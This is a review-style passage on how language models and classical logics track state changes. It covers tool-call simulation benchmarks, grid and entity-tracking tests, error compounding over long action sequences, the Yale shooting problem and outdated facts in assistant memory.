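Reasoning mode made little difference for most models. With it on, the models got 19% to 25% of the state-changing calls right. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 10% to 19%, but no other model's score changed by more than about two and a half points. The models still scored 99% or 100% when nothing should change.

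### What the gap shows about inertia

A program that always returns an empty list would score 100% on the calls that change nothing and 0% on the rest. Since a model can pass the first group without any reasoning, these scores don't show that current models have mastered inertia and struggle only with change.

The models weren't only defaulting to reporting no change, since they got over half of the single-change calls right in the larger set. A training experiment in the same paper also counts against that explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, only on calls that change something, so it never saw an example where the right answer was an empty list. It still left the state alone in 96% of the cases where it should. Before training, it scored only 51% on such calls, though some of those failures may have been malformed answers rather than spurious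 changes. So the format doesn't guarantee a near-perfect score, and the models must be getting something from the code.

Still, a model can correctly predict an unchanged state for the wrong reason. In one failed call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the message "Workout scheduled successfully". Its predicted state was correct in all 20 failed calls, so it must have predicted this message without adding a workout to the state. The scoring counts this as a correct prediction that nothing changed.

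On calls that do change the state, many of the errors are clearly missed updates. Liu and colleagues report that many models returned an empty list when a call made five or more changes. When models failed on calls with three or more changes, they left out newly added items in 68% to 79% of the cases where there were any, a much higher rate than for modified items. A typical omission is the log entry a tool writes in addition to its main job.

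Models also missed updates because they predicted that the call would fail. One call submitted three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates submitted within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. In another case, the state supplied to DeepSeek-V3.2 marked a task "in progress", but the model answered that the task was already complete. None of these answers lists a change, so they look the same as answers from a model that accepted the call but omitted every update.

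Other failures were unavoidable. In one of the login systems, checking a one-time passcode changes five values, including a timestamp taken from the clock when the call runs. The prompt doesn't contain that time. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five values that change and predicted four correctly, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so it received the same score of zero as GPT-5.4, which listed no changes.

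Values like this, which only exist once the code runs, appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. This flaw in the benchmark doesn't explain most of the gap. GPT-5.4 got 48 of these 250 calls right, or 19%. Leaving out the roughly 57 failures that involve a runtime value would raise this to about 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 would go from 8% to 10%. Calls with two changes may be affected more, because code often sets a status and records the time. This could be why several models did worse on two changes than on three in the original set, but the paper doesn't count runtime values for calls with fewer than three changes.

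All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the drop in accuracy on longer lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% of single-change calls right in the larger set. If its errors were independent, it would have got 66% right with two changes and 35% with five, but it scored 39% and 5%.

Liu and colleagues call the fall a "state-change cliff", but the results don't support as sharp a threshold as the name suggests. Difficulty depends on the kind of changes a call makes as well as the number. One call that makes ten changes, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, was easy for models because all ten entries follow the same template. Calls like this explain why some scores recover at seven changes. At the upper end of the original set, some change counts also have only four to six items, so a single answer can move a score by 17 to 25 points. The larger set has 100 items for each count and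 shows the same broad decline, so small samples can't fully explain it.

The score also doesn't separate spurious changes from missed updates on calls that do change something. One call was for an analysis of a single stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the correct changes for Toyota, then added a complete, unrequested analysis of Sony. This scored zero, as any missed update would, and the paper doesn't report how often such additions occur. The near-perfect scores are evidence that models rarely invent changes when a call has no effect, but not that they leave everything else alone while carrying out a change, which is the situation in the parcel example.

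Training helps somewhat with updates. The small model trained only on state-changing calls got about 31% of them right, more than any of the seven large models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for agents, reviews earlier work with similar results. Fine-tuning made simulations considerably more accurate in that work, but the gain depended on how complex the environment was and how much of its behaviour the training data covered.

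### Copying a grid in Grid-Bench

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked recent models for whole-state answers in *Grid-Bench*. Each world is a grid of 252 or 256 cells in two, three or four dimensions, and each cell contains a number. The prompt gives the starting grid, the exact rules and a list of events, such as recolouring a connected region or sliding pieces until they hit an obstacle. The model must return the final grid. It can reason first, but the reasoning and answer together can't exceed 128,000 tokens (word fragments).

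The answer lists only the nonzero cells, and any omitted cell counts as zero. If a cell should keep the value 2 but the model omits it, the answer makes a spurious change to zero. In a change list, which looks similar, the same omission would leave the cell unchanged.

When there are no events, the models only have to copy the grid. The six models did this perfectly in 188 to 192 of 192 cases, so copying 250 cells isn't difficult for them in itself. After a single event, the number of perfect grids ranged from 69 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 183 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The incorrect grids had a median of two to four wrong cells. In one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini made every required change but left out one cell that should have kept its value, which is an unambiguous spurious change.

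Xu and colleagues report accuracy separately for cells that should end up different from the starting grid and cells that should end up the same. They measure it after 16, 32 and 64 events rather than after one, so errors may already have accumulated. The table shows the results after 16 events for answers that contained a valid grid. Its last column shows how many cells a model would get right by returning the starting grid.

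| Model | Changed cells | Unchanged cells | All cells | Copying the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.0% | 89.4% | 82.4% | 63.3% |
| GLM-5 | 66.6% | 88.4% | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 62.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46.3% | 75.4% | 64.3% | 62.3% |

MiniMax M2.5 shows the parcel example's problem in a real model. Its overall accuracy is only two points higher than it would have been if it had ignored all 16 events. It got nearly half of the changed cells right but made errors in a quarter of the cells that should have stayed the same, and these gains and losses almost cancel out.

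All six models did better on unchanged cells, including after 32 and 64 events. However, an error on an unchanged cell can result from a missed update rather than a failure of inertia. If a model overlooks an event that places an obstacle, it may slide a piece too far in the next event and fill a cell that should have stayed empty, which is scored as an error on an unchanged cell.

### Which error is commoner in which format

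When models list changes, they miss updates much more often than they add spurious changes, at least in the counts so far. The large models in EnvSimBench almost never invented a change for a call that had none, but they often left out changes that the code required. Spurious additions like the Sony analysis happen in this format, but no one knows how often.

In whole-state answers, models often make errors both on facts that should have changed and on facts that should have stayed the same. An individual fact is more likely to be wrong if it should have changed, but usually many more facts should stay the same. Spurious changes outnumber errors on changed facts when p < s/(s + m), where p is the share of facts that should change, s is the error rate on unchanged facts, and m is the error rate on changed facts. In the grid results after 16 events, this threshold ranged from 16% for Claude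 5 Sonnet to 31% for MiniMax M2.5. About 37% of the cells had changed by then, so errors on changed cells outnumbered spurious changes for every model.

An ordinary action changes a much smaller share of the facts. If the same error rates applied to an action that changes 2 facts out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol would average about one spurious change and 0.1 errors on the 2 facts that should change. The error rates for a single action are probably lower than those after 16 events, and their ratio may differ. But unless spurious changes become far rarer relative to missed updates, most errors after a small action will be spurious changes if the model rewrites a large state, and missed updates if it lists only the changes.

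## Carrying a state through a long sequence of actions

An agent following a plan has to predict the result of each action from a state that it also predicted. Suppose that, given a correct state, a model predicts the whole next state correctly with probability p. If p is the same at every step and no mistake is later repaired, the state is still correct after n actions with probability pⁿ. At 98% per action, this is about 68% after 19 actions, the length of the longest sequences in ActionReasoningBench.

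Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps H a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Two models with almost the same score on a single-step test can therefore perform very differently on long sequences.

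### Where the simple model fails

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn, using a task that involves little besides bookkeeping. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to many common words. On each turn, the model is given one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

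Part of the reason is that errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, even though they counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Open models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. The accuracy of the reasoning-trained versions of Qwen3 on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

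A running total is also unusually hard to track correctly, because each total builds on the last, so an error carries forward. Later actions overwrite many other facts. If a model has truck1 at the wrong depot and the next action drives truck1 to depot2, the model can still get the new location right, even though the earlier error was never corrected.

Suppose a correct fact has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and the next action has a 10% chance of resetting a wrong fact correctly. The probability that the fact is wrong then levels off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. After 19 actions it is 15%, compared with 32% if nothing ever reset the fact. These rates are invented, but they show why pⁿ can be far too pessimistic for a question about only one fact.

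*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT was much better at getting individual facts right than at getting the whole state right. There are ten boxes and ten keys, and at each step the agent opens a box and takes a key. With two worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual facts right but got all 20 right in only 22% of cases. If the errors had been independent, it would have got all 20 right in about 19% of cases. Some of the individual facts were also right by luck, because a spurious change can cancel an earlier mistake.

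Yang tested whether later states were harder simply because they were more complicated. He skipped the early steps and gave the model the state they would have produced. The share of completely correct states rose from 22% to 46% with two worked examples, and from 36% to 60% with five. With invented names for the facts, the gain was 29 percentage points with two examples but only 2 with five. Each of these figures comes from 50 samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the number of updates seems to matter apart from the complexity of the state.

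### Recomputing the state or writing it down

Logicians distinguish two ways to answer a question about the end of a long story, regression and progression. Regression starts from the question and works back to the initial state. To find out where a parcel is, for example, one looks for the last action that moved it. Progression starts from the initial state and updates it after every action. This is more work for one question, but further questions then take little extra work. Wu and Liu add that regression becomes unmanageable when the sequence of actions is very long.

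A language model that answers immediately has to do something like one of these internally. Most research on this uses a task that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. The model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by up to 12 operations, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1, and then has to state what one of the boxes contains. If no operation affects that box, copying the initial description gives the right answer, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) breaks down scores by the number of operations affecting the box.

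Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied models during this task using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activations. In CodeLlama-13B, they probed the activations at the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For objects the text had mentioned, probes trained to predict which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

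So the model had the answer to the question but apparently no up-to-date record of all seven boxes. It also seems not to have applied the operations to the relevant box one at a time, layer by layer, because then the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from all over the text at once, when it reaches the question.

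This shortcut is closer to regression than to progression, though it doesn't follow the actions in order either. When an operation removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed, largely regardless of which box it came from. This error didn't show up in the original task because no two objects in it have the same name. Tang and colleagues wrote three new tests, with 300 items each, in which treating an object as removed from every box gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B wrongly left the object out.

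| Story | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat story is debatable because nobody can take a hat out of a box that doesn't contain it, so a reader might reasonably assume that the narrator got the number wrong. The two pills are a clearer case of spurious change, since an action on Box 0 altered the model's answer about Box 3. When the researchers erased the "removed" mark from the activations, the missing object came back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two tests, so the mark was causing many of those failures. Erasing it helped less with the peach, where the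 model also has to get the order of two operations right.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they answered without writing any reasoning. A simple probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The results are good evidence of how some models answer when they must do so immediately, but they don't show how a current reasoning-trained model works.

Models track a sequence of updates much more accurately when they write out the steps. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models arithmetic updates to follow without writing out the intermediate values. Average accuracy was 84.9% for a single update but 31.7% for three to seven. If accuracy had stayed at 84.9% per step, the models would have scored 61% on three updates and 32% on seven, so their average across that range was about as low as the score predicted for seven updates alone. From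 50 updates on, no model got more than 10% right. Telling the models to write out their steps, and giving them more room to do so, raised accuracy on the items with three to seven updates to 88.0%. Hou and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to the changed instructions rather than the extra room.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models to do many additions in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six with 80% accuracy, while its reasoning-trained relative R1 did over 100 and GPT-5 did 2,176. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examines written reasoning in agents.

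### Some updates are harder to track than others

The length of a sequence is a poor guide to its difficulty unless we also know what the updates do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four classes with names from algebra and introduces StateBench, a test of these classes.

| Class | What an update does | Example | What determines the answer |
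|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Sets a value permanently | x is 4 and can never change | The first assignment |
| Aperiodic | Replaces a value with a stated one | Alice enters the canteen | The last assignment |
| Soluble | Changes a value relative to itself | Add 5 to x | Every addition since x was last set |
| General finite | Also copies or swaps values | Alice and Carol swap rooms | The whole chain of swaps |

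In the first two classes, a model can find the answer by looking up one sentence, without knowing the state in between. Other actions depend on the current state. "Add 5 to x" gives a value for x only if the old value is known, and "Alice goes to wherever Carol is" requires knowing where Carol is at that moment.

Basic STRIPS actions belong with the aperiodic problems, because the last action that lists a fact among its effects determines whether that fact is true. Moving A onto C makes on(A, C) true whatever was true before. (This assumes that every action in the sequence is executable, since checking that requires the states in between.) If an action flips a light switch and its description doesn't specify whether the light ends up on or off, one has to count the flips, as in the soluble class. So a good score on Blocksworld projection may not carry over to a domain with switches.

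The paper also measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which altering a value could change the final result. The median is 0.08 for the two easier classes, 0.76 for soluble problems and 0.75 for general finite ones. This reflects the overwriting effect. If a model makes 100 updates at 98% accuracy each, its chance of getting every update that matters right is 85% when 8 matter and about 22% when 76 do.

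StateBench's problems have between 2 and 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. Each comes in six wordings, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. All four classes are generated from the same underlying sequences, so the harder problems don't simply have more variables or updates.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. The models did well on the two easier classes, but on soluble and general finite problems their accuracy fell with length and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Judging from the typical prompt lengths, that is several hundred to a few thousand assignments. ActionReasoningBench has only 19 actions, so the result doesn't mean that these models would lose track of an ordinary plan.

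It is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,176 additions, since a running total is a self-referential update too. StateBench requires models to keep several variables apart and wraps values around at a maximum, and the two studies prompted the models differently. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a sum doesn't have to be worked out in order, so their single-turn task may be easier than it looks.

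Wording also affects accuracy, at least for smaller models. Pretrained models with 275 million parameters scored close to 100% on r-trivial problems worded as "magic numbers" hidden in a text, but were near chance on the same problems worded as spreadsheet instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters also did better on long sequences in the "magic numbers" wording. The error rate per step therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the problem.

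### ProRAC: one action per call

Wu and Liu's ProRAC makes the model do progression explicitly, in three stages:

1. The model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the problem text.
2. For each action, the model first checks whether the preconditions hold in the current state. It then receives the state, the action and a domain description in English, and writes out the new state of every object.
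3. The model compares the final state with the question, one proposition at a time, and answers "true" only if all of them match.

ProRAC uses no solver and calls the model separately for each action, so a problem with 19 actions takes at least 21 calls. The table compares ProRAC with plain prompting and with the best of three other prompting methods on the partly corrected ActionReasoningBench. Two of the three ask for step-by-step reasoning, one with worked examples and one without, and the third takes a majority vote over five attempts.

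| Domain and task | Model | Plain | Best other method | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, state tracking | GPT-4o | 74% | 82% | 95% |
| Satellite, effects | GPT-4o | 79% | 83% | 100% |
| Satellite, effects | DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Visitall, executability | GPT-4o | 69% | 74% | 95% |
| Visitall, state tracking | GPT-4o | 80% | 93% | 53% |
| Visitall, state tracking | DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 87% | 69% |
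| Depots, state tracking | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 87% | 66% |

On TRAC, where no sequence has more than five actions, all three models scored 100% with ProRAC on every task. GPT-4o-mini's score on executability rose from 73%.

The samples are small. GPT-4o's percentages for Visitall state tracking are consistent with 15 questions, in which case its drop from 80% to 53% would be from 12 correct answers to 8. The Satellite percentages are consistent with 24 questions, which would mean GPT-4o went from 19 correct answers to 24. No single row of the table is strong evidence, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved in most domains and tasks, which is harder to explain by chance.

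Wu and Liu think ProRAC helps because each call has less text to process. This seems plausible and fits another result from Sinha and colleagues, who found that removing the earlier conversation made models less prone to repeat their own mistakes. Each ProRAC call includes the latest state but none of the model's earlier answers. However, ProRAC's prompts also include a domain description and examples that the researchers wrote by hand, and the comparison doesn't distinguish the effect of this material from the effect of using separate calls.

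In Visitall, the initial state lists every connection between neighbouring squares of the robot's grid. Wu and Liu suspect that the length of this list makes it hard for the model to extract the state and update it correctly. Later calls work from the extracted state and not from the original text, so the method cannot correct extraction errors. A connection omitted at the start stays missing, even though no action removed it. Executability questions need fewer of these facts, which could be why GPT-4o improved on them in the same domain.

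Accuracy also falls as pⁿ when the steps are run in separate calls. Wu and Liu acknowledge that an error in one step can spoil the later ones. ProRAC raises p, though perhaps not for a weak model, since GPT-4o-mini often did worse with it than without it.

### The errors under the three classical headings

Wu and Liu read the wrong answers from both ProRAC and ordinary prompting and sorted the typical mistakes. They counted both changes to unrelated objects and missing changes to related objects as frame problems. Strictly, only changes to unrelated objects are failures of inertia.

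In their Blocksworld example of the ramification problem, someone takes a block off another block and puts it on the table. The model records that the moved block is clear but not that the block underneath is now clear too. But standard Blocksworld descriptions list this among the action's direct effects, so a model that had such a description in its prompt only failed to apply a listed effect.

Under the qualification problem, they describe two mistakes about executability. In one, the model fails to recognise that all the preconditions hold. In the other, which was especially common with GPT-4o-mini, it invents an extra precondition and rejects a possible action. Both mistakes make the model too cautious, which is the opposite of overlooking a hidden obstacle. In a long sequence, one wrongly rejected action is enough to make the whole plan look impossible.

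A fourth group of errors has no classical name because these errors arise before any action. In a Depots problem with a crate on a pallet, the model extracted the crate's position correctly but didn't record that the pallet wasn't clear. Wu and Liu don't report how many errors fell into each group, so we can't tell from their analysis which of these problems is most harmful over a long sequence.

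## Yale shooting and persistence while time passes

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that waiting is hard to reason about correctly in logic, even though it changes nothing. In their story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who was alive at the start. Anyone who hears this concludes that the person dies, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms that logicians would naturally have written at the time.

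### A gun that unloads itself

Their inertia axiom uses a predicate for exceptions. In it, ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from being true:

f(s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → f(result(e, s))

One axiom makes a fact stay true after an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. Another makes a shot from a loaded gun fatal, and therefore abnormal with respect to staying alive. The logic then minimizes abnormalities. Circumscription, one version of this logic, keeps a history only if no other history's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

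Two histories survive. The table marks in bold where each one breaks inertia.

| History | Fact | Start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Gun loaded | not stated | yes | yes | yes |
| Intended | Person alive | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Unwanted | Gun loaded | not stated | yes | **no** | no |
| Unwanted | Person alive | yes | yes | yes | yes |

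The intended history has one abnormality, the person's death when the gun is fired. The unwanted history also has one, the gun becoming unloaded during the wait, so the shot has no effect. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so minimising abnormality can't eliminate either history. Only conclusions that hold in both histories follow, which leaves the weak result that the person dies or the gun becomes unloaded. Hanks and McDermott report the same failure for Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own non-monotonic logic.

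The problem arises because the death is itself an exception to inertia. A logic that minimises exceptions therefore allows an outcome in which the gun unloads itself and the death never happens, since that outcome has no more exceptions than the one in which the victim dies.

Choosing the history with the fewest changes can make the problem worse. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, uses a version in which the shot also empties the gun. The intended history then has two changes after loading, while the unwanted history still has one, so this rule selects the unwanted history.

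White also objects that the amount of change depends on the choice of fluents. Suppose we replace "alive" with "match", which is true when "alive" and "loaded" have the same truth value. This keeps the same information, because the person is alive exactly when "match" and "loaded" have the same truth value. The intended history then has one change, since "loaded" becomes false at the shot while "match" stays true. The unwanted history has two, because both become false during the wait. The intended history is now the one with fewer changes, even though the events in both histories are the same as before.

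### Requiring a cause for every change

Later solutions ask what caused a change instead of how many changes there are. White examines the causal rules of Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, which he prefers to read as rules of explanation. For his version of the story, where the gun is already loaded at time 0, they amount to this:

```
start:    "loaded at 0" and "alive at 0" need no further explanation
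effect:   a shot at t with the gun loaded at t
          explains "not alive at t+1" and "not loaded at t+1"
inertia:  F at t together with F at t+1 explains F at t+1
          (F can be any fact or its negation)
```

A history is acceptable only if the rules explain every fact in it. In the unwanted history, the gun is unloaded at time 1, after the wait. The effect rule can't explain this because nobody fired at time 0, and inertia could explain it only if the gun were already unloaded at time 0, so the rules exclude this history. In the intended history, inertia explains why the gun stays loaded through the wait, and the effect rule explains the death. Because the death has a cause, it no longer counts against a history.

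Reiter's successor state axioms get the same result by listing every action that can make the fluent "loaded" false, and waiting is not one of them.

Buccafurri, Faber and Leone, in *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance*, wrote the story as an answer set program. They put inertia into default rules and the effects of actions into strict rules that can override the defaults. In simplified notation, the main part reads:

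```
default:  loaded(T+1)       if loaded(T)
default:  alive(T+1)        if alive(T)
strict:   loaded(T+1)       if load(T)
strict:   not alive(T+1)    if shoot(T) and loaded(T)
strict:   not loaded(T+1)   if shoot(T) and loaded(T)
facts:    alive(0)  load(0)  wait(1)  shoot(2)
```

An answer set may contain only facts that some rule derives. No rule derives "not loaded" at time 2, because the gun was loaded at time 1 and nobody fired it then. The program therefore has a single answer set, in which the gun is loaded at times 1 and 2 and the person is dead at time 3.

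In classical logic, "a shot from a loaded gun kills" also licenses the reverse inference, that if the person survived the shot, the gun wasn't loaded. The unwanted history comes from applying inertia to the person's life first, then using this inference to conclude that the gun was unloaded. The rules of an answer set program run only from conditions to conclusions, so the program can't infer from the person's survival that the gun was unloaded.

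### Reasoning back from a surprise

Sometimes it is right to reason backward. In the stolen car problem, which Vo and Foo trace to a 1986 paper by Henry Kautz, somebody parks a car and later finds it gone. The equivalent with the gun is that someone loads it, waits, and then sees that it is unloaded. Inertia must have failed during the wait, and the reasoner has to work out when and why.

One early repair for the shooting problem was to prefer histories in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the original story, because the death comes later than the unloading. But in the stolen car problem, it implies that someone took the car just before the owner came back, when the evidence supports only that someone took it at some point while the owner was away.

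The murder mystery is a harder case for that repair. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* omits the statement that the gun was loaded and instead says that Fred is dead after somebody fires at him and then waits. People infer that the gun was loaded from the start. But if changes should come as late as possible, Fred survived the shot and died during the wait, so the gun must have been empty.

Causal rules handle this case well. We leave open whether the gun was loaded and treat Fred's death as an observation that any acceptable history has to match. If the gun was empty, the shot had no effect and nothing explains the death, so the gun must have been loaded. UT Austin's *Example*, part of a tutorial for the solver CCalc, describes the Stanford Murder Mystery, a version with the wait before the shot, and credits it to Andrew Baker in 1991.

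The method works only when the description includes a possible cause. In an exercise from the same tutorial, the reader asks CCalc whether the person can still be alive after the load, the wait and the shot, and CCalc reports that these assumptions are inconsistent. A human witness would instead suppose that the bullet missed, the gun jammed, or somebody took out the bullets during the wait. Vo and Foo raise a related objection to Turner's solution in default logic, which deliberately blocks backward inferences. They argue that a reasoner needs those inferences to explain why a victim survived or a gun turned out to be empty.

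Diakidov, Kakas and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Story Comprehension*, asked people to read a story in which Papa Joe aims his shotgun at a turkey and pulls the trigger, then opens the gun and finds no bullets in it. Most readers first thought the turkey was dead, then changed their answer to alive. A minority answered "alive" throughout, perhaps because they expected a story to make things difficult for the hunter.

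The researchers also built a program that reaches the majority's answers. Because the gun is not loaded when Papa Joe looks, the program infers that it was not loaded when he pulled the trigger. The program would withdraw this inference if its background knowledge included a rule that pulling the trigger empties the gun, because finding the gun empty afterwards would no longer show that it had been empty before.

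### A useful test for language models

No published study seems to test language models on controlled variants of the shooting story, although one may exist under another name. A correct answer to the original story is weak evidence of reasoning, because models have very probably seen both the story and its answer in training. Both appear in decades of research papers and in online teaching material like the CCalc tutorial.

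A model could also answer the Yale shooting problem correctly without tracking the gun, because people who get shot in stories usually die. There is also no reason to expect a language model to repeat the logical formalisms' mistake, since it doesn't minimise a set of abnormalities. A more informative test would be whether a model changes its answer when, and only when, the story gives it a reason to.

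A better test would keep the structure and replace the objects. For example, Mara fills an empty spray bottle with blue dye, and ten minutes later she sprays a white sheet with it. Filling the bottle corresponds to loading the gun, and the sheet being white corresponds to the person being alive. Small edits then produce matched versions:

| Edit to the story | Question | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
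| During the ten minutes her brother rinses out the bottle and dries it | What colour is the sheet? | White |
| During the ten minutes her brother rinses out the bucket and dries it | What colour is the sheet? | Blue |
| The sheet is still white afterwards | Was there dye in the bottle when she sprayed? | Perhaps not, but she may have missed or the nozzle may be blocked |
| The sheet is blue afterwards | Was there dye in the bottle when she sprayed? | Yes |
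| The story omits the filling, and the sheet is blue afterwards | Was there dye in the bottle ten minutes earlier? | Probably |
| The story omits the filling, and the sheet is still white afterwards | Was there dye in the bottle ten minutes earlier? | Probably not |

The bottle and bucket versions differ by one word. A model that associates spraying dye with blue sheets gets the bucket version right and the bottle version wrong, while a model that treats any interruption as important gets only the bottle version right. Scoring the two versions as a pair would catch both errors.

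Answers are harder to mark when the sheet unexpectedly stays white. A good answer allows for more than one explanation, rather than saying that the sheet must be blue or that the story is impossible, as CCalc does when the shooting victim survives. It would help to ask about both the bottle just before the spraying and the sheet at the end, because a model could answer "white" for the wrong reason.

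Invented words would make recall even less likely, but they carry no background knowledge. If Mara "mibs a dax", nobody can tell whether rinsing the dax undoes the mibbing unless a description says so. Nonsense words therefore suit questions that ask what will happen under stated rules, but not questions that require knowledge of real objects, such as how a blocked nozzle could stop a spray bottle from working.

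### How long is the wait?

The same axioms apply whether the wait in the shooting story lasts a minute or ten years. But ordinary facts go out of date. A kettle filled with boiling water is probably still hot ten minutes later, but not the next day.

Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, builds this into his theory of persistence. OSCAR is a reasoning program in which the fact that P was true at one time is a reason to believe P later, and the reason weakens as time passes. For a delay Δt its strength is

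2·d^Δt − 1

where d is a constant slightly below 1. If d is 0.99 per minute, for example, the strength is about 0.81 after 10 minutes and reaches zero after about 69. If we read d as the chance that a fact survives one more minute, zero is the point at which the fact is as likely to be false as true. In the shooting story, OSCAR gives conclusions about causes precedence over persistence, so the reason to think the victim is dead defeats the reason to think he is still alive.

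Pollock's published code uses a single decay constant for every fact it projects, which can't be right for both a kettle being hot and a person's home address. The formula does at least give different results for long and short waits.

Language model agents face the same problem whenever they use an old result. An agent might check that a shop has one lamp left, work on something else for three hours, and then promise the lamp to a customer without checking again. Nothing in its record contradicts the promise, so the agent would have to notice from the timestamps alone that its information is old. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a related mistake when it misread the wildlife timestamps in EnvSimBench, but one case isn't enough to establish how often agents overlook elapsed time.

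### Outdated facts in an assistant's memory

Chatbots that remember their users face a related problem when later evidence makes an old fact doubtful without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day, then months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The assistant shouldn't suggest cycling to work that week, even though the user never took back the earlier statement.

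The STALE benchmark has 400 such scenarios. A language model wrote them and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each scenario places the old and new conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, the new statement concerns a different fact that has consequences for the old one. Every scenario comes with three requests:

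- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded request takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An open request mentions neither fact, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, and both run on GPT-4o-mini.

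| System | Facts | Direct question | Loaded request | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | linked | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | same | 76 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | linked | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | same | 35 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | linked | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | same | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | linked | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | same | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 |
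| LightMem | linked | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| CUPMEM | same | 91 | 78 | 32 |
| CUPMEM | linked | 89 | 75 | 43 |

Gemini averaged 55% over all six settings, the highest of any plain model. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

Gemini recognised 92% of the changes when asked about them directly, yet it went along with the outdated premise in most of the loaded requests about the same facts, so ignorance of the change doesn't explain all of the low scores on loaded requests. This may reflect a tendency to be helpful, but a user who asks for a plan based on an outdated fact needs to know that the fact has changed.

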